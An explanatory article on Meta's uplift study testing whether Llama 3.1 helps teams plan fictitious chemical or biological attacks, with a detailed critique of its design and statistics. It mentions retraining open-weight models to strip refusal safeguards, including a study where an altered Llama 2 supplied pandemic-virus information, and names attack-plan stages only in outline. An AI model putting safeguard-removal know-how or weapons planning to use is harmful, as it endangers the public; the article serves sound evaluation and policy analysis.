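# Meta's chemical and biological uplift testing for the Llama models

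## What is uplift testing, and why did Meta apply it to Llama?

Llama is a family of large language models (computer models trained on very large amounts of text to generate text) from Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta lets the public download these models and run them on their own hardware. A model trained on a lot of chemistry and biology could in principle help someone plan an attack with a chemical or biological weapon, so Meta ran an experiment, called an uplift test, to find out whether Llama would. Teams of two planned fictitious attacks, some with the internet alone and some with a Llama model as well. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the paper that accompanied the release of its largest model, Meta reported that the model had made no significant difference to the plans and judged the risk from releasing it to be low.

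Specialists group chemical and biological weapons with radiological, nuclear and explosive ones under the abbreviation CBRNE. Meta designed its study with CBRNE experts, but the scenarios covered only chemical and biological attacks.

Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023 and Llama 2 later that year. Llama 3 followed in April 2024, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, which updated both versions and added one with 405 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 and 3.3 came out later in 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, before Meta moved on to a successor, Muse Spark, in April 2026. In the July 2024 paper, Meta calls the 3.1 models "Llama 3" for brevity, but all the results are for 3.1. The finding about "Llama 3" therefore applies to the July 2024 models, not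 the April 2024 ones.

### Uplift and the control condition

Meta defines uplift as the "additional risk introduced by new technological developments compared to using existing available technologies", and gives web search as its example of an existing technology. By this definition, a model that correctly explains some dangerous piece of chemistry provides little uplift if the same person could have found the explanation through a search engine. It may still provide uplift when it gets facts wrong, by helping its user read papers faster or notice a gap in a plan. An exam that the model takes alone therefore can't measure uplift. Testers have to compare people who attempt a task using the model with a second group who attempt it without the model.

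That second group, which has the internet but not the model under test, is the control condition. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that experts mark attack plans out of 100, and that teams average 44 with the internet and the model but 40 with the internet alone. The uplift is 4 points. Without the control average, nobody could tell how much the model contributed to the 44. An average of 40 without the model means that the participants' own knowledge and the web account for nearly all of the score. If the control average were much lower, the same 44 would be a reason for alarm.

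The subtraction is only fair if the groups are alike in everything else, including the task, the time allowed and the participants' training. Scores also vary from team to team for reasons unrelated to the model, so the analyst has to test whether a gap of 4 points is larger than chance would produce. A finding of "no significant uplift" means that chance could explain the gap, even if the gap wasn't zero.

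Meta's chemical and biological study assigned separate teams to work with the internet only or with the internet and Llama. Its cyberattack study, reported in the same paper, instead tested each participant under both conditions. Meta recruited 62 internal volunteers, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each tried a simulated hacking challenge with the internet only, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama. This design controls for differences between people, but participants had practice by the second round, and the two challenges may not have been equally difficult. Meta found insignificant uplift for both experts and novices.

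In both studies, the participants who used Llama also had internet access. The studies compared the web alone with the web plus Llama, which is the realistic comparison because anyone who can download Llama can also use a search engine.

### Open weights and refusal training

"Weights" is the everyday word for a model's parameters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls a model open-weight if the public can download its parameters. It distinguishes this from "open source" because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and the training pipeline. Meta's executives have generally preferred to call Llama "open source".

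A user who has a model's weights on their own machine can run the model, retrain it for another purpose and pass copies to others. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set such models apart. The two that matter most here are that the developer can't, by default, see what people do with the model, and can't take it back. The developer can persuade hosting sites to remove the file, but people who already have copies can keep and share them.

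Refusal training trains a model to decline harmful requests. For Llama 3, Meta collected adversarial prompts, which ask for something harmful either openly or in disguise, and "borderline" prompts, which resemble them but are harmless. Annotators wrote suitable responses to both kinds. Meta trained the model to imitate those responses, then trained it further on pairs of a better and a worse response to the same prompt. It tracked how often the model gave an answer that broke Meta's policies and how often it refused a harmless question. Both rates matter because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on safety but be useless.

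Training of this sort changes how a model responds to a request, but it doesn't guarantee that the underlying knowledge is gone. Kapoor and colleagues observe that users who hold the weights can retrain a model until its safeguards no longer work. Llama 3.1 users don't even need to do that, because Meta published each size both with and without the later stage of training, where the company adds its safety measures. Meta had filtered the training text of the version without this stage, but that version never learned to refuse. A low rate of harmful answers in Meta's tests therefore describes only the version with the later training. An uplift test is meant to measure what the model can contribute to a harmful project, which is separate from how often it declines.

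### Why the test before release carries more weight

A company that runs a model on its own computers has other chances to catch a mistake. It can put content filters around the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, points out that such a company also controls every point of access and can enforce its rules there. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction*, an article sharply critical of Meta, contrasts it with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which can patch a hosted model when somebody finds a new way around its refusals and ban customers who abuse it.

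A pre-launch test can be wrong, perhaps because the participants were poor at using the model or because somebody later finds a way to get much more out of it. A company that hosts its model can discover the error from the way people use it, and can then restrict the model or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model learns of the error late, if at all, and can do little about it. Tse and colleagues describe open release as one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Withholding a harmless model would therefore delay Meta by some months, while publishing a dangerous one would be permanent.

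Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should start to worry at a lower level of capability for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. They also want developers to assess what a well-resourced person could get the model to do by training it further, rather than assess the model as released. Their advice is more credible because some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models and would have to meet the stricter standard.

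Kapoor and colleagues, however, warn against treating closed release as safe in itself, since the safeguards on hosted models also fail, and some companies let customers retrain hosted models in ways that weaken their refusals. Open weights also let outside researchers check a developer's claims against the actual model, and let defenders adapt it to their needs. Meta might accept some risk in releasing Llama for these reasons, but it cannot reverse the release, so the quality of the earlier test matters a great deal.

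### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what other available tools and models already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues built their method for judging open models around this idea (one of the 25 authors worked at Meta). An analyst first describes the threat, the risk that exists without open models, and the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, asks how hard the new risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, recorded a high-level consensus that this was the right way to assess openness.

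An uplift test can provide evidence of added risk, but uplift and marginal risk are not quite the same. Meta's control teams had the web, so its study measured what Llama adds to the web. An assessment of marginal risk may also compare Llama with the hosted chatbots that anyone can use. If those already give the same help, publishing the weights of an equally capable model might add little risk, even if both beat web search by a wide margin. But a hosted model with effective refusals and an operator who watches for abuse doesn't give the same help as an unmonitored copy on a private machine. How much the comparison favours release therefore depends on how good the hosted models' safeguards are, which Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to examine rather than assume.

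The baseline also changes over time. Once a model is released, it becomes one of the existing tools that the next model is compared against, so the next model looks less risky. Tse and colleagues caution that small increases in risk can become substantial over successive releases, even if each release looked acceptable on its own. Testing against the web alone, without language models, avoids this problem because that baseline changes less.

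### What pressed Meta to test

Meta wrote in its July 2024 paper that it wanted to know whether Llama 3 could "meaningfully increase the capabilities of actors to plan" chemical or biological attacks.

When Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023, it offered the weights only to approved researchers. Within days, somebody had put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg dated 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before the release. They acknowledged that open models benefit research and competition. But they asked what assessments Meta had made, whether it had guidelines for when a model should not be public (for instance,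 because it was highly capable at particular tasks), and whether it could publish documentation like OpenAI's report on GPT-4.

The senators listed harms such as spam, fraud, malware and harassment. They did not mention chemical or biological weapons, so the letter is evidence of pressure to assess releases in general, not to run this particular test.

The debate over Llama came to include biological weapons later in 2023, when researchers retrained Llama 2 to remove its safeguards and reported that the altered model gave some participants in a hackathon nearly all the key information needed to obtain a pandemic virus. Kapoor and colleagues, who reviewed this study and six others on misuse, found no evidence of marginal risk in it, because the information was already on the public internet. The hackathon had no group using only the internet, so it could not show what Llama 2 had added. Kapoor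 and colleagues also cited two studies from early 2024, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, that did make this comparison for language models and found no significant increase in access to the information an attacker would need. Checking the claim about Llama 2 required the same kind of comparison, and these studies gave Meta a method for it.

The last push came on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, when Meta and 15 other companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If no mitigation could keep a model below its thresholds, they would not "develop or deploy a model or system at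 all". The commitments are voluntary and don't single out any type of weapon. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, however, 27 nations at the same summit agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, including help with building biological and chemical weapons.

It is unclear how much the Seoul promise explains the Llama study. Meta published the results only two months after signing, a short time to design, pilot, run and score such an experiment, so the work may well have begun earlier. The promise's effect on Meta's later safety policy is easier to trace. The companies had also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and Meta (2025) did so in February 2025 with its Frontier AI Framework, which cites the commitments in its first sentence.

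## How was the Llama 3 study carried out?

Meta first mentioned an uplift test on 18 April 2024, in the model card for the original Llama 3. (A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, intended uses and test results.) In a short passage on CBRNE risks, Meta wrote that it had repeatedly tested the safety of the model's responses during training. It also said it had involved outside CBRNE experts in an uplift test, to assess how well the model could provide expert knowledge and lower the barriers to misuse, compared with what people could achieve using web search.

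Meta wrote little else about the CBRNE uplift test in the April model card. It didn't describe the participants, the task or the scoring, and it gave no result. In the next paragraph, on cybersecurity, Meta did give a result, writing that Llama 3 was as safe as models of similar coding ability or safer.

Meta published a fuller account three months later in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The study in that paper tested the 3.1 models, and Meta didn't explain there how it relates to the April test. The April test may have been the "preliminary study" mentioned in the paper, or a separate exercise with a different method.

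In the July study, experts rated attack plans written with and without a model, a common design that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also describes. Studies with this design differ a lot in who takes part, how long participants get and how the experts' ratings are converted into a score.

### The participants and their task

Meta recruited people with previous experience in relevant areas of science or operations (the non-scientific side of an attack, such as logistics and avoiding the police). It grouped them by skill level into teams of two. Members of low-skill teams had no formal training, while those on moderate-skill teams had some formal training and some practical experience.

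It isn't clear how Meta could select people for their experience and still end up with teams that had no formal training. Those recruits may have taught themselves, or worked in a relevant field without studying it. Meta gave no further criteria, so another laboratory couldn't recruit a matching group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, gave more exact criteria. It set a maximum level of education for each type of weapon and, except for nuclear weapons, a minimum. Biology participants, for example, needed at least one completed college-level course in a field such as microbiology, but could not have finished a life sciences degree.

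Neither of Meta's skill levels included advanced scientists. Meta wrote in *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), a blog post accompanying the release, that it had looked at threats involving "low and moderate skilled actors", in line with research on other capable models. This focus makes sense if the worry is that a model will let many more people attempt an attack, since experts already have much of the knowledge a model could supply. By contrast, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review of the evidence, reports that half of the 100 participants in OpenAI's earlier study of GPT-4 had doctorates in biology. Meta's study did not test whether Llama would help people with that much training.

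Each pair produced one plan, so working in pairs halved the number of results to analyse. A hypothetical study with 60 participants would yield only 30. Gupta and colleagues had their participants work alone, so each person supplied at least one plan, and about a third also supplied a version revised with the model's help. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) is a closer precedent for Meta's approach. In that study, which Kapoor and colleagues cited as evidence on marginal risk, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had 45 participants work in 15 groups. Pairs or small groups are arguably more realistic, because partners can divide the work and catch each other's mistakes. They may also need a model less, if each partner already supplies some of what the other lacks.

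Each team had six hours to write a fictitious operational plan for either a biological or a chemical attack. The plan had to cover four stages:

- acquisition, which means obtaining the agent or what is needed to make it
- production, which means making it in sufficient quantity
- weaponization, which means turning it into something that can cause harm
- delivery, which means getting it to the target.

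Meta wanted detailed plans that dealt with practical obstacles, including restrictions on materials, the demands of real laboratory work and the need for secrecy. A team couldn't do well just by identifying a dangerous substance.

A real attacker would have much longer than six hours, and the limit could distort the result in either direction. A model that saves its user a day of reading would look more useful under time pressure than over several months, when the control team could do the reading too. But people may also need more than six hours to learn to use a model well. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which novices had up to 13 hours, and those with language models did significantly better than those with only the internet on nearly all the tasks. That doesn't show that more time would have changed Meta's result, because the tasks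 were computer-based biology problems rather than attack plans, and the participants could use several models.

Nobody carried out any part of a plan. In the paper, Meta claimed only to have tested whether Llama helps people "plan" an attack. The blog post and Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card for the July release, broadened this to "plan or carry out". The card's one sentence on the study gives no method or result, so it doesn't support the broader wording. The only evidence the study could provide about carrying out an attack was the opinions of experts who read the plans. Peppin and colleagues stress that, besides a plan, an attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and they knew of no study linking better access to information to success at the later stages.

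### What the Llama teams had that the control teams didn't

Meta analysed the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter models separately as well as together, so different Llama teams must have used different sizes. The paper doesn't mention random assignment, but RAND's researchers assigned their groups at random, which guards against the more able teams ending up with the model, for example. Gupta and colleagues also tried to balance their groups by people's experience with language models, which is sensible because experience can affect how much people get out of a model.

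The teams with Llama didn't use a bare chatbot. Meta connected the model to three kinds of tool.

**Web search.** Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, and models recall their training data unevenly. A search tool lets the model find relevant pages and base its answers on them. Meta also enabled it to read PDF files, the format most scientific papers come in.

Before the exercise, Meta ran a keyword search to collect hundreds of relevant scientific papers and loaded them into the system. Llama 3.1 can take in about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, enough for perhaps a dozen papers, so it couldn't read them all at once. Instead, the system used retrieval-augmented generation, which finds the passages that best match a question and gives them to the model with the question. The model can then answer from the text of a paper, which should reduce invented detail.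 Meta said it preloaded the papers to test this capability.

Meta let Llama write and run Python programs and send problems to Wolfram Alpha, an online service that computes answers to mathematical and scientific questions. Teams could then get computed figures from Llama, which matters because language models are unreliable at long calculations when they produce the answer one token at a time.

Meta had a good reason to test the model with tools. The 3.1 models were the first in the Llama 3 series that it had trained to use them, and the July model card lists integration with third-party tools among the release's new capabilities. Anyone who downloaded the weights could build a system like the one tested, so a test without tools would have covered a weaker system than people could assemble themselves. Meta's blog post says the tests included "examining how tool integration could aid an adversary".

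The Llama teams had a model, a calculator and a ready-made collection of papers, while the control teams had to find any papers themselves. If the Llama teams had done much better, Meta could not have told from the scores alone whether the model or the collection was responsible. But Meta found no significant uplift, and the extra help strengthens that finding because it gave the Llama teams a better chance of outperforming the control teams. How much better depends partly on whether the models still refused requests, which Meta didn't state in its account of the study.

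Meta didn't specify whether control teams could use chatbots hosted online, but it called the condition "web-only", which suggests that they couldn't. Some later testers have deliberately chosen a different baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned with either Beam, the model under test, or Kimi K3, an existing model. The trial estimated what Beam would add to a world that already has Kimi K3.

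### How experts scored the plans

Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each of the four stages in the finished plans on several measures. Meta gave as examples scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection, and the probability of success in both the scientific and the operational work.

Using several measures is sensible because a plan could describe the chemistry correctly but too briefly for anyone to follow, or be full of detail that is wrong. This matters particularly when some teams have a language model, which can produce pages of fluent, specific text, because graders who scored only detail would reward length.

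Meta didn't report whether it hid from the graders which teams had used Llama. A grader who expects the model to help may read its users' plans more generously, and one who thinks chatbots are overrated may read them more harshly. Gupta and colleagues hid this information from their graders.

Experts disagree about how likely a plan is to work, especially when nobody can try it out, so Meta used a Delphi process to reduce the effect of individual bias. In a Delphi process, experts first score separately, then see one another's scores without names attached and may revise their own. This repeats over several rounds. The anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most senior or most talkative expert.

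In an invented example, three experts score the scientific accuracy of one plan's production stage out of 100. In the first round they give it 20, 30 and 70, an average of 40. The third expert sees that the other scores are far lower, looks again and finds that a step she had accepted would fail. In the second round the scores are 25, 30 and 35, an average of 30, which depends less on who graded the plan.

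The Delphi process also encourages agreement, which may lead an outlier to give up a correct view. Sometimes that person is the only one who has understood the plan. Gupta and colleagues instead had at least two technical and two operational experts score each plan independently, and added another expert when two scores were too far apart (for instance, by 3 points or more on an 11-point scale). They then averaged all the scores, including the dissenting ones. In the Beam trial, a single expert scored every plan, so nobody could check that person's judgement against another's. Meta's procedure was more careful than the Beam trial's, but Meta didn't publish the number of experts, the number of rounds or how much the scores changed.

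### From many scores to one

After the Delphi process, Meta combined each plan's scores from the different stages into one score. It didn't publish the formula. The simplest method would be to average the scores, as the table below does for a hypothetical control team's plan.

| Stage | Scientific accuracy | Detail | Detection avoidance | Probability of success | Stage average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
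| Acquisition | 50 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Production | 30 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Weaponization | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Delivery | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |

The pooled score is the average of the last column: (40 + 30 + 30 + 50) ÷ 4 = 37.5.

Now suppose a team with Llama matches the control team at three stages but scores 60 for production, where the control team scored 30. Its pooled score is (40 + 60 + 30 + 50) ÷ 4 = 45. The 30-point gain in production raises the pooled score by only 7.5 points, which is much easier to mistake for ordinary variation between teams.

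The gain could even disappear from the pooled score. The teams had only six hours, and one that made rapid progress on production with Llama might have kept working on it and neglected the other three stages. If it lost 10 points at each of those, its pooled score would be (30 + 60 + 20 + 40) ÷ 4 = 37.5, the same as the control team's. An analyst with only the pooled scores would conclude that Llama had made no difference.

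A gain at one stage may matter more than its effect on the average suggests, because an attack succeeds only if every stage does. For example, if four independent stages had invented success probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, the whole attack would succeed with a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.02. Raising the second probability to 0.4 would quadruple this to 0.08, but would raise the average of the four only from 0.475 to 0.55. The average can also overstate a gain, because if one stage has no chance of success, help with the others raises the average without making the attack more likely.

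Other studies have tried to deal with this. According to a secondary account by AI CERTs, a certification company, RAND's judges scored plans for biological and operational plausibility and combined the two scores by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product). A plan that scores near zero on either one therefore does badly overall. Gupta and colleagues asked their experts to estimate the chance that the complete plan would succeed, and also analysed each stage separately. Under their rules, one measure at one stage can be enough to show material uplift. The difference must be statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range, both for people who write a plan with the model from the start and for people who use it to improve a plan they wrote without it.

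This approach revealed distinctions that one overall score might have hidden. In the chemical part of the study, access to the model improved the operational side of existing plans but not the science. The uplift met the full test only in the radiological part, and Amazon then added safeguards and tested again before wider release. Amazon tested a different model about two years later, so its results don't imply that Llama 3.1 had a similar hidden effect. But Meta had scores for every stage and could have reported them. The breakdowns it mentioned were by model size and type of weapon.

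Pooling the results into one score per plan does have advantages. Testing five measures at each of four stages makes 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% standard about one of them will look significant by chance alone. Researchers correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison, as Gupta and colleagues did, but then they need more participants. A single score avoids this problem, and it is also the better choice if a model helps a little with everything.

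### The preliminary study and the power analysis

Meta ran a preliminary study to check the design. The study included what Meta called "a robust power analysis", which it said ensured that the sample was large enough for statistical analysis. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means missing a real effect of that size one time in five.

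To work out how many teams it needs, a researcher has to decide on the smallest difference worth detecting and estimate how much scores vary between teams in the same condition. A preliminary study is a good way to get that second number. For two groups of equal size, 80% power and the usual 5% standard of significance, a common approximation is

n ≈ 16 × (s ÷ d)²

where n is the number of teams in each condition, s is the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of how widely they spread around their average) and d is the difference to detect.

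Suppose that, in the invented plans above, scores at each stage have a standard deviation of 20 points and a team's score at one stage is independent of its scores at the others. Averaging the four stages then halves the standard deviation, to 10 points. Detecting the 7.5-point gain in the pooled score would take 16 × (10 ÷ 7.5)², or about 28 teams in each condition. Detecting the 30-point gain in production alone would take about 7, or about 10 after a correction for testing four stages. In reality, teams that are good at one stage are probably good at the others too, so the pooled scores would vary more and the study would need more than 28 teams per condition to detect the same gain.

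If Llama instead adds 7.5 points at every stage, detecting the gain from one stage alone would take about 114 teams in each condition, compared with 28 from the pooled score. Meta's scoring method was therefore better suited to detecting broad, modest help than to detecting a large gain at one difficult stage.

A single unusual result can also distort a small study. The Beam trial had 20 participants, and one person in the Kimi K3 group earned about 85% of that group's combined score. According to the trial's report, individual plans could substantially affect the averages. Preliminary studies are usually small, so their estimates of how much scores vary can be far off, and any sample size calculated from such an estimate would then be wrong too.

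Meta's design required a large sample. Two skill levels, two types of weapon and three conditions (the control and two sizes of Llama) make 12 possible combinations. Meta didn't report whether it filled all of them. Even three teams in each would have required 36 teams, or 72 people, plus experts to grade 36 long plans over several rounds. Meta didn't publish the number of teams or the effect size assumed in its power analysis.

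## What does the finding of no significant uplift show?

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports the results in three sentences. Meta's analysis of the expert-scored plans showed "no significant uplift in performance related to usage of the Llama 3 model". This held when Meta compared all the teams that had Llama with the web-only teams, and when it looked separately at each model size (70 billion and 405 billion parameters) and each type of scenario (chemical and biological). After validating the results with CBRNE experts, Meta concluded there was a "low risk" that releasing the models would increase the danger of chemical or biological attacks.

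Those sentences contain no numbers except the model sizes. Meta didn't publish how many teams took part, what they scored, the size or uncertainty of the difference between conditions, or which statistical test it used. Readers can't tell whether the teams with Llama scored higher or lower than the others.

Meta also gave no separate results for its low-skill and moderate-skill teams. It introduced its list of breakdowns with "e.g.", so it may have made this comparison without publishing it. The two groups could easily have differed, because moderately skilled people are better at spotting a model's mistakes and beginners have more to learn from it. If Llama added 8 points to the plans of moderate-skill teams and nothing to those of low-skill teams (invented figures), the average gain across equal numbers of each would be only 4 points. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a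 review, recommends that evaluators report uplift by user group and level of expertise.

Meta did report the sample size for its cyberattack study, 31 experts and 31 novices, which allows a rough estimate of what the study could detect. Each volunteer completed one challenge with Llama and one without. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two results, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations among the experts, or about 0.36 among all 62 volunteers. Nobody outside Meta can make a similar estimate for the chemical and biological study.

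### Why "not significant" isn't "no effect"

By the usual standard, a gap isn't significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large more than 5% of the time. The model may have no effect, its effect may be small compared with the variation between teams, or the study may have had too few teams to detect one.

In the earlier invented example of plans marked out of 100, control teams might average 40 and teams with Llama 43, with a standard deviation of 10 in each condition. With 25 teams per condition, chance alone would produce a gap of 3 points or more about 29% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, would run from −2.5 to 8.5 points. With only 10 teams per condition, chance would produce such a gap about half the time, and the interval would run from −5.8 to 11.8 points.

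Neither result is statistically significant, so a developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift" for both. But the first study suggests that a gain of 10 points is unlikely, while the second is compatible with one. A published confidence interval would let readers tell whether a gain of that size was still plausible.

Meta could also have run an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. In an ordinary test, the analyst assumes that the model makes no difference and gives up that assumption only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. In an equivalence test, the analyst starts by assuming that the model makes a difference at least as large as some chosen margin, and the data have to rule that out. The 10% threshold that Gupta and colleagues used would be 10 points on this scale. With that margin, the study with 25 teams per condition passes, because its interval stops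 at 8.5. The study with 10 fails, because its interval extends to 11.8. (Equivalence tests normally use a slightly narrower interval, but both verdicts stay the same.)

Choosing the margin is hard because someone has to decide how much help to a would-be attacker is tolerable. But Meta must have already faced nearly the same decision when it chose an effect size for its power analysis.

Even a difference and a p-value (the probability of a gap that large by chance) would have made Meta's finding easier to interpret. The LessWrong post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* gives both for the RAND Corporation's study of biological attack planning. Teams with one language model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams on a 9-point scale, with a p-value of 0.87. Teams with a second model scored 0.56 points lower, with a p-value of 0.25. If the estimates are approximately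 normal, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −1.3 to 1.6 points for the first model and from −1.5 to 0.4 for the second. RAND's result is therefore decent evidence that the second model didn't help much, but it is compatible with a gain of a point and a half from the first.

Even the summary of OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is also more informative than Meta's account. It reports that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, which was too small to be conclusive, so readers at least learn that the observed difference was in the worrying direction.

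Secrecy doesn't explain these gaps. It is a good reason to withhold attack plans, but an attacker would learn nothing useful from the number of teams or the width of an interval. Gupta and colleagues published the size of every group in a similar study.

### How large an effect could Meta have missed?

The sample-size formula from the previous section can be rearranged to give the smallest difference that a study is likely to detect. With n teams in each condition, 80% power and a two-sided 5% test (one that counts a large gap in either direction), it is

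smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An observed gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for 80% of studies to find a significant gap. The table applies the formula to three illustrative sample sizes, because Meta gave no value for n.

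| Teams per condition | Smallest detectable difference (standard deviations) | In points, if the standard deviation is 10 | Share of control teams that an average Llama team would then beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 12.5 | 89% |
| 25 | 0.79 | 7.9 | 79% |
| 50 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 71% |

Even with 10 teams in each condition, which requires 40 people, Meta could have reliably detected a benefit from Llama only if the average team using it outperformed about 90% of control teams. A smaller benefit could still be very useful to an attacker.

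The previous section described an invented team that gained 30 points at the production stage but only 7.5 in its pooled score. If Llama had that effect on every team, a study would detect it about 39% of the time with 10 teams per condition, about 76% with 25, and about 96% with 50. Meta's finding of no significant uplift would therefore be weak evidence against such an effect if the study had 10 teams per condition, but strong evidence if it had 50.

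### The subgroup results

Meta wrote that its finding of no significant uplift "holds true" for the subgroups. Each subgroup is smaller than the full study, so a real uplift is less likely to reach statistical significance there, and the subgroup results add little confirmation.

In the hypothetical minimum from the previous section, 36 teams are divided equally among the control condition and the two sizes of Llama. (When groups differ in size, 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ replaces 2/n in the formula.) Comparing all 24 Llama teams with the 12 control teams, Meta could reliably detect a difference of about 0.99 standard deviations. The detectable difference rises to 1.14 for the larger model alone, with 12 teams against 12, and to 1.40 for the chemical scenarios alone, with 12 Llama teams against 6 control teams. For the larger model in the chemical scenarios, with 6 teams against 6, it is 1.62. With groups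 this small, the approximation also understates the difference needed for reliable detection.

Subgroup tests are still worth doing, because averaging can hide an effect that exists in only one part of a study. Suppose Llama raised scores by one standard deviation in the chemical scenarios and not at all in the biological ones. The average effect across all 36 teams would be half a standard deviation, and Meta would have about a 29% chance of detecting it. The chance of detecting the effect in the chemical subgroup would be about 52%. Meta's results therefore count against a very large effect confined to one type of weapon, but they are much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

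### How far to trust the power analysis

Meta's best answer to these objections is its power analysis. There is no reason to doubt that Meta did the calculation, but the estimates it used could have been badly wrong.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of its kind, which had this problem. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. The participants attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus, and the main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. The researchers planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. Only 5 of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) and 4 of the 77 in the model group (5.2%) did.

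With so few successes, the trial could not estimate the main outcome precisely. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's statistical power using the internet group's actual success rate. They found about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The plan failed even though they had consulted experts and run pilot tests, and readers can see this because they published their assumptions along with the results. Meta's readers would have no way to find out if something similar happened in its testing.

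The usual statistical standards may also be wrong for this decision. They allow a 20% chance of missing a real effect but only a 5% chance of a false alarm, which is reasonable if a false alarm is the worse mistake. But when Meta releases open weights, missing a real effect is worse, because Meta can't recall them. To cut the chance of missing a difference of half a standard deviation from 20% to 5%, Meta would need about 104 teams in each condition instead of 63.

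In a commentary in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) argued that neither the RAND study nor the OpenAI study should be considered conclusive, and questioned whether statistical significance was the right test. He noted that one of OpenAI's results was significant before the company corrected for multiple comparisons. This correction reduces false positives but increases the chance of missing a real effect, so it makes a finding of no significant uplift more likely.

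Meta's conclusion of "low risk" therefore depended on the judgement of its CBRNE experts as well as the statistics. The experts may have had good reasons. They had presumably seen the scores, and perhaps plans that were hopeless with or without Llama. But Meta didn't say what they checked when they validated the results, or whether any of them disagreed.

### Would better plans mean more dangerous people?

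Even a very large study would have measured only the quality of written plans, which could overstate the danger because writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. Two studies from early 2026 suggest how big the difference can be. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks rose from about 5% without language models to over 17% with them, and their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high. Hong and colleagues gave novices models of about the same generation from the same three companies and found no significant improvement in their laboratory work.

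Their participants' experience helps to explain this. Over the eight weeks, those with models became less convinced that the models were helping. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. For one task, the models frequently suggested the wrong materials. A grader might well give high marks to a fluent plan that would fail because of poor technique or the wrong materials.

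But a written plan can also understate the danger. Participants finish it within six hours, before any experiment has gone wrong, so it doesn't show how much a model might help with a failed one. In the laboratory trial, participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, though few in either group completed the core tasks. They also grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. Still, someone with a year to work might benefit from a model's help in the laboratory in ways that a six-hour exercise would not show.

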